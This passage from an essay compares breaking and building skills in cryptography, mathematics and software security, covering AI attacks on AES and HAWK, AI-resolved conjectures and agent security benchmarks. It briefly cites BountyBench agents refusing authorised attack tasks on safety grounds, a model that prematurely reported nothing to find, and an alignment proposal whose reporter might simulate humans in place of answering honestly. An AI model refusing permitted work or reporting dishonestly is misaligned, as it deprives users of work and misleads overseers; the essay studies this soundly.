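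Bernstein had an interest in the answer. He co-wrote attacks on four of the submissions in his list, and he was suing for the release of NIST's internal documents. He also co-designed several submissions, including Classic McEliece, NTRU Prime and SPHINCS+, none of which he lists as broken. But anyone can check his classifications against the published attacks, and his rule for doubtful cases lowers the failure rates. His own record is an example of one person being skilled at both breaking and designing.

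The contest also shows that revising a design can fix it or make it worse. After attackers broke the original version of a signature scheme called Picnic, its designers produced one that avoided the attack, and NIST took the repaired version into the second round. With DME, attackers broke several newer versions too. The qTESLA and MQDSS teams revised designs that nobody had broken, and attackers then broke the revised versions with attacks that did not break the originals. In the small example with six designs, an attack could only remove candidates, but revising a real design can add a new flaw.

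### Breakers who also built

The best-known success is AES, which Vincent Rijmen and Joan Daemen designed and NIST adopted in 2001. Rijmen had earlier published an attack with Bart Preneel on MacGuffin, a cipher that Schneier co-designed, and Daemen had helped find keys for which another cipher, IDEA, was unusually weak. Schneier sets both results as exercises in his course. Rijmen and Daemen's careers fit Snow's rule well, but so would the careers of many codebreakers whose own designs have been forgotten.

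Lars Knudsen is a useful comparison because he was at least as accomplished a breaker. He published attacks on both versions of the LOKI cipher and later worked on attacks against several others. He and Kaisa Nyberg also designed a cipher with a proof of security against differential cryptanalysis, a method in which the attacker feeds in pairs of messages and studies how the difference between them changes inside the cipher. Other researchers broke it with higher-order differentials, an extension of the method that compares larger groups of messages. Knudsen had written about this extension in 1995. His skill at breaking ciphers and the proof against one kind of attack were not enough to make the cipher sound.

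Designers at IBM had a similar advantage in the 1970s when they created the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the US standard before AES. Don Coppersmith, a member of the team, disclosed in 1994 that they had already known about differential cryptanalysis and had chosen the cipher's substitution tables to resist it. They kept the method secret, and academics rediscovered it many years later. This is about the clearest case of knowledge of an attack improving a design. The knowledge helped against differential cryptanalysis, but in 1993 Mitsuru Matsui published a different attack, linear cryptanalysis, which looks for approximate equations linking the message, the scrambled text and the key. He soon used it to carry out the first experimental attack on the full cipher.

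Using differential cryptanalysis to redesign a cipher can work for one team and not for another. Xuejia Lai and James Massey proposed a cipher called PES, applied differential cryptanalysis to it with Sean Murphy, and redesigned it as IDEA. LOKI's designers also redesigned their cipher to resist differential attacks. Knudsen then published an analysis of the new version, and Matsui and two colleagues published a linear attack that worked on both versions.

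In a more recent case, Ward Beullens and his rivals broke each other's designs. Rainbow was a signature scheme that had reached the third round of NIST's contest. In *ROUND 3 OFFICIAL COMMENT*, Beullens (2020) announced two attacks on it. The better one lowered the security of Rainbow's three sizes by 20, 40 and 55 bits. Each bit lost halves the attacker's work, so losing 20 bits cuts the work by a factor of about a million. Within hours, Bo-Yin Yang replied for the Rainbow team that the attacks were fundamentally correct and that new parameters would follow. In 2022 Beullens published another attack, which recovered a secret key for the smallest second-round version in an average of 53 hours on a laptop.

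Beullens had also helped to design LUOV, another of the 69 submissions. A group that included Yang broke it and could forge a signature in under 210 minutes. After his first attacks on Rainbow, Beullens designed a new signature scheme, MAYO, which is one of the nine candidates in NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026). Thom Wiggers, in *History*, a log of attacks on signature schemes, marks one of MAYO's parameter sets, MAYO-2, as broken. An attack that Ran published in 2025 reduced its security to about 113 bits, below the 128-bit threshold. The same attack weakened UOV, an older scheme on which MAYO builds, but NIST still advanced both.

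Beullens designed LUOV, which was broken, before he attacked Rainbow, and the better MAYO afterwards. Practice at breaking may explain the improvement, but so may his several more years of general experience, and attackers have had less time with MAYO than with LUOV. None of these careers lets us separate the effect of practice from that of talent, and they all belong to people whose work was prominent enough to attract attackers. They show that excellent breakers sometimes publish flawed designs, which is evidence that skill at breaking is not sufficient for designing well. They are only suggestive about the other two meanings of transfer.

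### Proofs and safety margins

Designers try to guard against attacks that nobody has thought of, using tools that a codebreaker doesn't need. One is a reduction, a proof that anyone who could break the scheme could also solve a mathematical problem that people believe is hard. The designer can then concentrate on whether that problem really is hard, instead of considering every attack within the proof's assumptions.

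Bernstein doubts that anyone has shown how much security proofs help. A proof that a scheme is as secure as itself would technically be a reduction, so requiring proofs is meaningless without also specifying which problems count as hard. Advocates of reductions cite individual failures that a proof would have prevented. An opposing survey collects failures of schemes that had proofs but doesn't count failures of schemes without them. Neither kind of evidence shows whether proofs lower the failure rate.

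Proofs can also contain mistakes. *Measuring LLMs' Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the team behind CryptanalysisBench, a test of AI codebreaking, as saying that a language model found a previously unknown error in the published security proof of KINDI. KINDI was one of the 48 schemes that survived NIST's first round. An error in the proof doesn't provide an attack, but it removes a reason to believe that the scheme is secure.

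The other tool is a safety margin. AES with a 128-bit key scrambles the message in ten rounds. Cryptanalysts practise on versions with fewer rounds, and have found attacks on the seven-round version that are faster than trying every key. The other three rounds slow every encryption, but they keep those attacks from working on the full cipher and leave some room in case someone finds a better one.

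A small advance came in July 2026. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude Mythos Preview improved the best attack on seven-round AES. The older attack builds a huge table of intermediate results and searches it for matches. At one stage, the attacker has to guess among 256 values before each lookup. The model found a fingerprint that is the same for all 256, which makes the guess unnecessary. The fingerprint takes longer to compute, but the attack is still 200 to 800 times faster overall, depending on how one measures running time. The attacker still needs about 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages encrypted under a single key, which is far beyond anything practical, and the full ten-round cipher is unaffected.

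The model's first runs ended with a report that there was nothing easy to find in the most-studied cipher in existence. After a researcher told it that models tend not to try because they assume the problem is impossible, the model reorganised its search and began to make progress. It found the main idea three days into a later run. Anyone who had stopped after the first runs could have mistaken a barely started search for evidence that no better attack existed.

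Checking the result took much longer than finding it. Nobody can run the full attack, so the researchers tested its parts and projected the computing resources the whole attack would need. According to The Hacker News (2026), they ran a complete attack only on a small AES-like cipher with a 24-bit key. The counterexample was therefore a long argument about computing resources, and someone had to check every step. Two researchers, neither an expert in cryptography, needed nearly a month to become confident that the method was right.

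### HAWK: an AI breaks a design by expert breakers

The break of HAWK was much more serious. HAWK was a signature scheme in the same NIST contest as MAYO, and it had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. On 28 July 2026 Anthropic published an attack on it by Mythos Preview, and the HAWK team withdrew the scheme a day later.

The security of HAWK rests on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The secret key is a matrix *B* that describes a simple grid using short vectors. The public key is the matrix *Q = B\*B*, where *B\** is *B* with its rows and columns swapped and each entry replaced by its complex conjugate. Roughly, *Q* gives the lengths of the secret vectors and the angles between them, but not the vectors themselves. An attacker who finds any matrix *B′* with *B′\*B′ = Q* can sign messages in the owner's name.

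The grid has 2*n* dimensions, where *n* is the number in the scheme's name, so HAWK-512 has 1,024 dimensions and HAWK-1024 has 2,048. An attacker works on one block of dimensions at a time, looking for the shortest vector in each, and the computation required rises exponentially with the size of the block. HAWK's designers had calculated that an attacker would need blocks of 452 dimensions for HAWK-512 and 940 for HAWK-1024.

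Van Gent and Pulles (2025) had shown the one known way these numbers might come down. If an attacker knew an unusual symmetry of the grid, the problem would shrink to one of at most half the size, and HAWK would lose half its bits of security. They knew of no symmetry an attacker could use this way, but Mythos Preview found one.

The entries of *B* are built from a number *ζ*, and the new attack compares *B* with *τ(B)*, the matrix one gets by replacing *ζ* with −*ζ* throughout. Straznickas and Weis, in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, describe it in three steps:

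1. The attacker considers the matrix *V = B⁻¹τ(B)*. Computing it directly would require the secret key, but *V* also satisfies two sets of linear equations that the attacker can write down from the public key. The solutions of those equations form a new grid with only *n* dimensions, and *V* is one of its shortest vectors.
2. The attacker finds all the shortest vectors of the new grid. There are *n* + 2 of them, and a method by the cryptographer Léo Ducas finds them by working in *n*/2 + 1 dimensions at a time.
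3. A simple test picks out *V* and −*V* from the rest. The method of van Gent and Pulles then turns *V* into a working key.

The largest search is now in 257 dimensions for HAWK-512, down from 452, and in 513 for HAWK-1024, down from 940. Straznickas and Weis estimate that recovering a key now takes 2¹⁰⁸ gates for HAWK-512, down from 2¹⁵⁰, and 2¹⁸² for HAWK-1024, down from 2²⁸⁸. Nobody could carry out either attack. To show that the method works, Anthropic's researchers ran it on HAWK-256, a small version that the designers had published for attackers to try to break. The work required fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million, and The Hacker News gives an expected running time of three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. The recovered key signs messages that NIST's reference software accepts, so anyone can check the result by running the program.

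Anthropic says the discovery took about 60 hours and $100,000 in computing charges. Several copies of the model worked together to read the literature, try out ideas and run experiments. One copy rejected the crucial idea as infeasible, a second found a way to make it work, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed. The person in charge had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in lattices, and mostly gave advice about project management, such as how to keep track of ideas. This is Anthropic's account of its own model, but the HAWK team confirmed the most important result, that the attack roughly halves the necessary block size.

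NIST lists Ducas among HAWK's designers, and Ludo Pulles was another, so members of the team had developed both methods the attack depends on. Ducas had also helped to break DRS, one of the 69 earlier submissions, and to design Kyber, which NIST later standardised. If a record of breaking schemes were enough to produce sound designs, this team should have produced one. They lacked only one part of the attack, a symmetry. Earlier attacks on related problems had relied on complex conjugation, and NIST had noted in its second-round report that those techniques did not seem to apply to the numbers HAWK uses.

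The team had faced a similar problem in 2024, when Luo and colleagues found a different symmetry that broke the mathematical assumption behind HAWK's security proof. That symmetry did not reveal a secret key, and the team rewrote the assumption to allow for it. The repair did not address the new symmetry, and in 2026 the proof again offered no protection. *Summary of the HAWK attack* explains that the proof was correct, but that the underlying problem was easier than the designers had estimated.

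HAWK's safety margin was too small to make up for the mistake. In the earlier contest, NIST required that an attack take at least 2¹⁴³ gates. Breaking HAWK-512 was thought to take 2¹⁵⁰, a margin of seven bits, but the attack cut that by 42 bits to 2¹⁰⁸. HAWK-512 is therefore broken by Bernstein's definition, although an attack that needs 2¹⁰⁸ gates is still impractical.

HAWK-1024, at 2¹⁸², is still above that floor, so the obvious repair is to use something like it wherever HAWK-512 was supposed to be enough. But doubling the parameters this way gives up much of the advantage in key size and signing speed that made HAWK attractive. The team considered this repair and another that uses more complicated lattices, and concluded that either would make HAWK uncompetitive. In the notation of the previous section, they could still satisfy the security condition, but no longer within the budget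 *c*.

HAWK takes its numbers from a family based on powers of two. Straznickas and Weis also show that the attack does not work for families based on powers of a single odd prime, so a builder might start there. He would still have to find out whether such a scheme is fast, has small keys, and resists other attacks.

AI systems now have cryptography scores similar to the breaker score defined earlier. CryptanalysisBench contains 191 tasks, and The Hacker News reports that five models broke between 65 and 86 percent of the easier schemes and between six and twelve of the full-strength ones. Anthropic gives no comparable figure for designing schemes. It expects human designers to use models like Mythos Preview to improve their standards, and hopes AI will play a crucial part in designing new schemes "further in the future".

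## Mathematics: finding counterexamples and finding proofs

A mathematical proof covers every case, including the ones nobody has thought of, so mathematicians can be certain of a general claim, while cryptographers rarely learn for certain that a cipher is sound. A mathematician who disproves conjectures does a breaker's job, and one who proves them does a large part of a builder's. Both can usually show that they have succeeded, so mathematics should be a good place to compare the two skills.

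### When one object is enough

In 2017 Thomas Courtade asked whether a certain inequality between volumes holds for convex shapes (shapes without dents) in every dimension. It involves adding shapes together, where *K* + *L* contains every point one can get by adding a point of *K* to a point of *L*. If the inequality held, any three convex shapes *K*, *L* and *B* would satisfy

*V(B)* × *V(K + L + B)* ≤ *V(K + B)* × *V(L + B)*

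where *V* stands for volume. Sra (2026), in *GPT, the Counterexample Machine*, describes three four-dimensional shapes that violate it. The four volumes, in the order above, are 28, 108, 68 and 44, so the left side is 3,024 and the right side is only 2,992. One "there is" has defeated a "for all". In two dimensions the inequality is true, and showing that took an argument about every possible trio of flat convex shapes.

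Some counterexamples need a proof that they work. Another problem in Sra's collection is whether every polynomial of a certain kind comes from a single matrix by a certain formula. GPT-5 Pro found a polynomial that does not, but to show this Sra had to rule out every possible matrix. He used a theorem that other mathematicians had already proved for matrices of that size.

OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, is an extreme case of a counterexample that is hard to check. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a prize for proving either that smooth flows stay smooth or that they can break down. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang et al., 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI released a construction of a flow whose speed grows without limit in a finite time. The construction is a counterexample in form, but the manuscript is 166 pages long because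 it also has to prove that the flow behaves this way.

### Euler's formula and the hollow cube

The philosopher Imre Lakatos gave the best-known account of how proofs and counterexamples work together. His book *Proofs and Refutations* (1976) is an imaginary classroom conversation between a teacher and students about polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces. According to Euler's formula, a polyhedron with *V* corners, *E* edges and *F* faces satisfies *V* − *E* + *F* = 2. For example, a cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2.

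A cube with a smaller cubical hollow inside it has a surface made of two separate cubes, so it has 16 corners, 24 edges and 12 faces, and 16 − 24 + 12 = 4.

The easy response is to exclude the hollow cube, either by saying it was never a real polyhedron, which Lakatos calls monster-barring, or by limiting the formula to solids without hollows. Neither helps with a square picture frame with bevelled faces, which has a hole through the middle but no hollow. It has 16 corners, 32 edges and 16 faces, so the count is 0.

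A better repair starts from the proof, which the teacher takes from Augustin-Louis Cauchy:

1. Remove one face and stretch the rest of the surface flat. This lowers *F* by one, so it remains to show that *V* − *E* + *F* = 1 for the flat network.
2. Draw diagonals until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the count stays the same.
3. Remove the triangles one at a time from the outside. Each removal takes away either one edge and one face, or two edges, one corner and one face, so again the count stays the same.
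4. One triangle is left, and 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

The hollow cube fails at step 1 of Cauchy's proof. If we remove a face from the outer cube, the inner one is still a closed box, which we can't stretch flat. Cauchy's proof relied on the unstated assumption that the surface of any polyhedron will flatten once a face is removed. The picture frame violates the same assumption. Adding the assumption to the theorem as a condition excludes both solids, along with any others that violate it, including ones nobody has thought of yet. The repair loop needs this sort of repair when there are too many designs to test individually.

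The repaired theorem is still false. A small cube in the middle of a larger cube's top face makes a solid with 16 corners, 24 edges and 11 faces, so corners minus edges plus faces is 3. The surface can be flattened, but step 2 fails because the larger cube's top face is now a ring, and a single cut from its inner edge to its outer edge adds an edge without dividing the face in two. The theorem needs a second condition that excludes ring-shaped faces.

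A student could find the hollow cube just by counting, without having seen Cauchy's proof. But the class needed the proof to learn what the hollow cube and the picture frame have in common, because it gave them steps to test each solid against. So the better theorem required both the counterexamples and the proof. Lakatos condensed real history into an invented conversation, and it shows how one skill can help the other, not how often one person has both.

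Mathematicians can also prove a statement by working out what a counterexample would have to look like and showing that none can exist. Suppose we want to show that every whole number above 1 is prime or a product of primes. If there were exceptions, one of them would be the smallest. It couldn't be prime, so it would be the product of two smaller numbers above 1. Those are too small to be exceptions, so each is prime or a product of primes. That makes the number we started with a product of primes too, which contradicts the assumption that it was an exception.

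### Students who attempt both

Ko and Knuth (2009) asked undergraduate mathematics majors to write proofs and counterexamples about continuous functions, and found that the students had difficulty with both. This finding alone doesn't show whether the students who were better at one task were also better at the other.

In a survey from the same year, 46 of 60 students at a Canadian university said they were comfortable disproving statements by counterexample, and 36 said they were comfortable with direct proof. These totals don't show whether students comfortable with one were more likely to be comfortable with the other. Anywhere from 22 to 36 students could have been comfortable with both, and we would expect about 28 if the two were unrelated, so the correlation could be positive, negative or zero. Self-reported confidence is also a poor measure of success at either task.

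Some educators have tried to train proof-writing by teaching thirteen-year-olds to defend a general claim by working out what a counterexample would be and showing that none can exist. In one case study, a student used the method to construct and criticise indirect arguments. In a later one, students who had taken the lessons still had ideas about proof that interfered with their use of the method. These case studies have no comparison group, so they can't measure a training effect.

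### What AI systems settled in 2025 and 2026

The longest public record of AI work on open mathematics concerns the problems of Paul Erdős, who posed more than a thousand. Thomas Bloom keeps an online list of them. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) reports that 685 of the 1,105 problems on the list were open on 31 October 2025, meaning roughly that at least one professional mathematician had searched the internet for a published solution without finding one. GPT-5 quickly located solutions to ten. Scientific American later reported that AI tools had helped to move about 100 problems into the solved column since October 2025, mostly by searching the literature rather than by proving or disproving anything new.

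New solutions followed, including one to Problem 728, which the mathematician Terence Tao described as a milestone because an AI system had solved it "more or less autonomously" and nobody had found the result in earlier work. A public wiki tracked such cases until June 2026. Jiang and colleagues, who include Tao, counted 57 problems there on which AI worked with little human involvement and 116 to which people contributed significantly. These categories don't separate proofs from disproofs, and they include partial and incorrect solutions.

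*Short proofs in combinatorics, probability and number theory II* (Alexeev, Putterman and colleagues, 2026) presents an internal OpenAI model's solutions to five Erdős problems. At least two are disproofs, and at least one is a proof. The human authors, who work at OpenAI, worked through the arguments and rewrote them for clarity.

The broadest count comes from *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (Jin, Ke and Sui, 2026), which covers all 32,944 mathematics papers posted to the main preprint server between 1 March and 20 August 2026. In 1,712 of them, the authors disclosed that AI had made a substantial mathematical contribution. These 1,712 papers discuss 717 named open problems. Their authors claim to have proved the conjecture in 329 cases and disproved it in 181. Another 93 problems were partly resolved, 103 remained open and 11 were unclear.

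For this count, a language model read each paper and recorded its claims, but nobody checked the mathematics. Some entries are plainly not open problems. For example, the fifty oldest "resolved" ones include the Ramanujan–Nagell theorem, which Trygve Nagell proved in 1948.

Other people or a computer checked at least part of the work for the most prominent results. The computer checks use Lean, a program that verifies every step of a proof written in its formal language.

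| Problem | What the AI system supplied | Who or what checked it |
|---|---|---|
| Erdős's unit distance conjecture | Disproof | Nine mathematicians, who wrote their own account |
| The Jacobian conjecture | Disproof | Anyone can, by direct calculation |
| The cycle double cover conjecture | Proof | Lean; people also wrote an exposition |
| Zeros of the Riemann zeta function | Proof of a better bound | Lean, for some statements; a separate preprint reached the same bound |
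| Navier–Stokes | Construction of a flow that breaks down | Lean, for the formal statements; the Clay Institute was in no hurry to evaluate it |

Checking the two disproofs at the top involves very different work. The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery* traces the Jacobian conjecture to Ott-Heinrich Keller in 1939. The conjecture is that if a polynomial map's Jacobian determinant (a measure of how the map stretches volume near each point) is the same nonzero number everywhere, then another polynomial map reverses it. Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 wrote down a three-dimensional map for which this fails. A reader can check it by computing the determinant and confirming that two different inputs give the same output.

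The unit distance conjecture is about the largest number of pairs, among *n* points in a plane, that can be exactly one unit apart. As Physics World explains, Erdős thought this number could grow only slightly faster than *n*. OpenAI's model had to describe larger and larger sets of points and prove that they all have more such pairs than the conjecture allows, because no single set can refute a claim about growth. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), by Noga Alon, Bloom and seven other mathematicians, sets out the argument for human readers.

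OpenAI's largest release came in October 2026, and Jiang and colleagues counted 719 manuscripts in it, grouped into 372 families of results. Some manuscripts come with Lean proofs, but coverage varies by statement. On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because they shared a sign error that invalidated a supporting construction.

### Why the counts do not measure skill

By Jin and colleagues' figures, AI-assisted papers report almost twice as many proofs of conjectures as refutations. That ratio depends on how many open conjectures are true, as well as on how good AI is at each task. Suppose that 80 out of 100 open conjectures are true, and that a system can prove a quarter of the true ones and disprove half of the false ones. It will publish 20 proofs and 10 disproofs, even though its success rate is twice as high for disproofs. Nobody knows how many open conjectures are true, so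 we can't infer from the ratio of published results whether AI is better at proving or disproving.

The distinction between true and false conjectures also doesn't match the distinction between proofs and constructions very well. If a conjecture says that some object exists, finding the object proves it. Early in 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 solved an open problem about splitting a network into closed routes that each visit every point once, with a general construction.

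Computers are also especially good at some kinds of refutation. A random search found the shapes that answer Courtade's question, along with dozens of others that would also have worked. Sra had already shown by hand in 2022 that the inequality fails, but his argument didn't produce an example. A program can refute a conjecture by testing many candidates until one violates it, even if nobody knows why the conjecture is false. There is no equivalent of random search for proving a claim about infinitely many cases.

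People's beliefs affect which problems are left for AI to solve. Erdős often said that he believed the unit distance conjecture, and Alon and colleagues list "seriously trying to disprove it" separately in their commentary. If mathematicians spend most of their time trying to prove the conjectures they believe, the easier refutations may still be available to anyone who tries. An AI system that finds them deserves credit for trying, but it may not be unusually good at breaking conjectures.

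The problems are far from a random sample in other ways too. Combinatorics supplied by far the most open problems in Jin and colleagues' collection, and 36 of the 717 were first posed in 2026. Failures mostly go unreported. OpenAI says it posed about 4,000 problems to get its October collection, but it then selected and grouped the results, so dividing 372 by 4,000 doesn't give a success rate. A project that used Google DeepMind's Aletheia to screen 700 Erdős problems listed as open is more informative. The researchers judged that the project had addressed 13 of them, of which five seemed to be new solutions and eight were already in the literature.

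The First Proof project comes closer to a builder score, because it gives every system the same problems and reports the failures. Its organisers collect research problems whose solutions nobody has published. When they tried the first ten on AI systems early in 2026, they got confident proofs of all ten, but only two were correct. In the third round that October, thirty experts marked five systems' anonymous answers to ten new problems. An incorrect proof could lose marks, and a blank answer scored zero. The systems passed nine, seven, four, three and none of the problems. Because the problems were different, these results don't measure improvement since the first round. To test whether skill at proving correlates with skill at refuting, someone would have to give the same systems an unlabelled mixture of true and false conjectures and score each kind separately.

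So far, the AI record supports only a loose correlation between skill at refuting and skill at proving. OpenAI and Anthropic have each produced models that prove hard theorems and models that refute famous conjectures, within a few months of one another. General improvement in mathematical reasoning could explain both. These results don't show that skill at refuting is sufficient for proving, since nobody chose the models for their skill at refuting alone.

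The best counterexamples do help a builder, because knowing where a claim stops being true suggests what the correct theorem might be, although someone still has to prove it. Sra observes that some of his counterexamples "locate a boundary". One inequality in his collection holds for every positive whole-number exponent and fails for every other positive exponent. Another holds for up to five variables and fails at six.

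### Checking a proof and checking a proposal

When two mathematicians disagree about a proof, they can usually find the line they disagree about. Quanta Magazine describes how a mathematician named van Doorn posted progress on an Erdős problem, and Tao soon claimed in a comment to have found a flaw. The two traded remarks until Tao accepted the argument. Even an outstanding mathematician like Tao had raised a false alarm, but the argument was written in enough detail for van Doorn to clear it up the same day.

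Lean makes this kind of checking mechanical, but Jiang and colleagues stress that it confirms only that a proof establishes the formal statement it was given. People must still decide whether that statement captures the original problem. A refutation can also fail to address the original problem. Sra mentions an allegation that an AI system's disproof of the Connes rigidity conjecture is invalid because it used a group that the conjecture's conditions exclude.

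Alignment proposals have no agreed standard of proof. We could try to repair the SmartVault proposal as Lakatos's class repaired Euler's formula, by finding the hidden assumption and making it a condition. The result would be something like "if training produces the direct translator rather than the human simulator, the reporter will answer honestly". That is true, and a suitable version could probably be proved in Lean. But the condition in Euler's formula is useful because anyone can check whether a solid's surface will flatten, and nobody can yet check which reporter a large neural network contains.

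## Security: attackers, defenders and the people who do both

Software security has far more scores for how well people break and build than alignment does, because anyone can test a program by running it. Organisations also employ people in roles that resemble breaking and building. A red team is authorised to try to break into an organisation's systems, and a blue team defends them.

A red team is fairly easy to score. The organisers of an exercise choose a target, such as a customer database, and the red team wins if it gets a copy. Scoring the blue team is harder. The organisers can measure how quickly it notices an intrusion and whether it keeps everything running, but a week without incidents may only mean that the red team was bad. Blue teams also tend to defend systems that other people designed, so a good record at defending systems is not the same as being good at building them.

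Parker, Hicks and colleagues (2019) point out in *Build It, Break It, Fix It* that security contests also tend not to require anyone to design a secure system. In capture-the-flag contests, every team runs an identical system full of bugs, attacks the other teams' copies and tries to protect its own. In cyber-defence contests, teams guard a system that the organisers hand them. Programming contests do require people to design software, but they mostly ignore security.

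### Three contests with 156 teams

Parker and colleagues therefore set up contests in which teams could do both jobs. They ran three in 2015 and 2016, and 156 teams took part. Most participants had just finished a series of online cybersecurity courses and had about ten years of programming experience. University students joined the second and third contests.

Each contest had its own problem:

- a log of who enters and leaves the rooms of an art gallery, which an attacker who holds the file but not the password must not be able to read or change
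- a cash machine and a bank that exchange messages over a network, while an attacker sits between them
- a database whose users can give one another permission to read or change particular entries

The builders had about two weeks to write their programs. A program earned 50 points for each required test it passed and between 0 and 50 for each speed or size test, depending on how it compared with the best and worst entries. The breakers then had two weeks with everyone's source code. To claim a bug, they had to submit a test that exposed it, and a computer usually judged the test by running it on both the entry and a reference program. Builders lost 25 points for each ordinary bug and 100 for each security failure. The breakers gained the same amounts, but teams that found the same bug shared the points.

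Parker and colleagues used regression to compare breaking teams that had also qualified as builders with those that had not, holding the other measured factors constant. A team qualified if its own program compiled and passed the required tests, and 115 of the 141 breaking teams did. The qualified teams found about 4.0 more security bugs than the others (95 percent confidence interval 0.13 to 7.92). If qualifying made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 4.5 percent of the time (*p* = 0.045).

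The result is less clear for the overall breaking score, which also counts ordinary bugs. Teams that had qualified scored about 1,260 points more, but the interval runs from 316 points fewer to 2,836 more, and *p* = 0.119. The evidence for the security bugs is also a little weaker than its *p*-value suggests, because the analysis compared models with every combination of the chosen factors and kept the best one. This kind of selection tends to make the factors it keeps look more significant than they are.

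The result shows that teams that could build a working program were better at finding security bugs in other people's programs, but choosing builders by their breaker scores would require evidence that better breakers are better builders. Qualifying was also much easier than building something secure. Some programs passed every required test but stored the gallery's log as plain text.

The finding is a correlation with at least two possible explanations. Writing a program may teach people where similar programs are likely to go wrong, so that building trains them for breaking. Or the teams that qualified may just have been better programmers, or more committed to the contest. Of the 26 teams that did not qualify, 18 had tried and failed, and the other eight had not started. Parker and colleagues think the first explanation is intuitive, but they accept that the second may contribute. Nobody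 assigned teams at random to build or not.

The contests did produce data for the reverse comparison, because 115 teams both entered a working program and attacked other people's. But the regressions that predict the quality of a team's program use factors such as the team's size, experience and programming language. They leave out how well the team did at breaking, which anyone with the records could add.

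### What the secure programs had in common

The odds that breakers would find a security bug were about 11 times as high for a program written in C or C++ as for one in a safer language that checks types before the program runs. The C and C++ programs earned more points at first because they were faster, but breakers later found security bugs in 17 of the 21.

The teams whose programs held up best tended to use existing code for the hard parts. One cash-machine team sent all its messages through OpenSSL, a standard encryption library, so a rival would have had to break OpenSSL first. No library did most of the job for the database, and the best programs put every permission check in a single function. Choices like these rule out a whole class of flaws before anyone has found an example. A person could learn to make such choices by studying attacks, but also by reading a good textbook on software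 design.

Breaking the programs took little sophistication. The breakers mostly tested unusual cases that the builders had forgotten, and automatic bug-finding tools gave no significant advantage. Larger teams found more security bugs, about 1.2 more per additional member, because reading code is easy to divide among several people. Designing a secure program is harder to divide, although larger teams may also have built slightly safer programs (*p* = 0.051).

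In the last phase, builders could repair their programs and recover points by showing that several bug reports had the same cause. One repair often covered many reports, and for the gallery log, 375 repairs covered 2,252. But many teams repaired nothing, and the repairs covered just under 25 percent of the accepted reports for the log, under 40 percent for the cash machine and 45 percent for the database.

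Parker and colleagues suspected that teams far from the top had nothing to gain from making repairs, and that students who already had enough points to pass the course didn't bother. For the third contest, they gave lower-placed teams from outside the online courses a chance of a prize, but found no sign that this led those teams to make more repairs. These figures are therefore better evidence about motivation than about skill at repair. A repair loop with human builders could have the same problem if the builders have little reason to fix the flaws that are found.

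### Students who are good at debugging

Studies of student programmers have looked at whether good debuggers are also good at writing programs. Debugging combines some of a breaker's work with some of a builder's, because it means finding errors in a program and fixing them. Fitzgerald and colleagues (2008) studied 21 students in *Debugging: Finding, Fixing and Flailing*, and Ahmadzadeh, Elliman and Higgins (2005) had earlier examined the same skill in *An Analysis of Patterns of Debugging among Novice Computer Science Students*. Most of the good debuggers were good programmers, but many good programmers were not good debuggers.

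Suppose that out of 100 students, 40 are good programmers, 20 are good debuggers, and 15 are both. A good debugger then has a 75 percent chance of being a good programmer, compared with 40 percent for a student picked at random. But a teacher who accepts only good debuggers will turn away 25 of the 40 good programmers. If cipher design worked the same way, Snow's rule about trusting only designers who had spent years breaking codes would select good designers but reject many others who were just as good.

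This correlation doesn't show whether practice at debugging improves programming. It could arise just because students who cannot program struggle to understand someone else's code well enough to debug it. The students were also beginners looking for accidental mistakes, and nobody was trying to exploit their programs.

### AI agents on the same 40 flaws

Researchers can test the same AI agent on both attack and defense and score each one. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 40 flaws in 25 real software systems. Companies had paid outsiders between $10 and $30,485 for reporting each flaw. The agents had three kinds of task: find a flaw without knowing what it is, exploit a flaw using a description of it, and patch a flaw using a description of it. They got up to three attempts at each task.

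| Agent | Found a flaw | Exploited a described flaw | Patched a described flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 5% | 57.5% | 87.5% |
| Codex CLI with o3-high | 12.5% | 47.5% | 90% |
| Codex CLI with o4-mini | 5% | 32.5% | 90% |
| Custom agent with o3-high | 0% | 37.5% | 35% |
| Custom agent with GPT-4.1 | 0% | 55% | 50% |
| Custom agent with Gemini 2.5 | 2.5% | 40% | 45% |
| Custom agent with Claude 3.7 | 5% | 67.5% | 60% |
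| Custom agent with DeepSeek-R1 | 2.5% | 37.5% | 50% |

Across the eight agents, the rates for exploiting and patching are almost unrelated, with a correlation of about 0.12, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect positive one.

Most of this seems to come from the software around the models. Claude Code and Codex CLI are built for programmers and have special tools for reading and editing files, while the custom agents could only type commands. The model o3-high patched 35 percent of the flaws as a custom agent and 90 percent in Codex CLI, but its exploit rate rose only from 37.5 to 47.5 percent. Zhang, Ji and colleagues suggest that the editing tools help with patching but do little for attacks.

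The five custom agents ran different models in the same software, and their exploiting and patching scores have a correlation of about 0.80. Five agents are too few to be conclusive, and the models date from the first half of 2025. But we would expect this correlation if more capable models are better at both jobs and the tools then raise one score without the other.

The breaker score defined earlier is closer to finding an unknown flaw than to exploiting one that someone has already described. The correlation between finding and patching was about 0.78 across all eight agents, but the best agent found only five of the 40 flaws and two agents found none, so one or two lucky finds could change the correlation a lot.

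A system may also score low on attack because it refuses to attack. Codex CLI with o3-high refused on safety grounds 14.1 percent of the time, while the custom agent with the same model refused 0.37 percent. Anyone comparing breakers by their scores has to separate what a system can't do from what its developer told it not to do.

### A contest that paid more for patches

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, tested both skills on a larger scale in its AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025. The teams built systems that had to find and patch flaws in real open-source software without human help. According to *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), the organisers gave one or two points for an input that proved a flaw existed and three to six for a patch, because a patch saves a developer more work.

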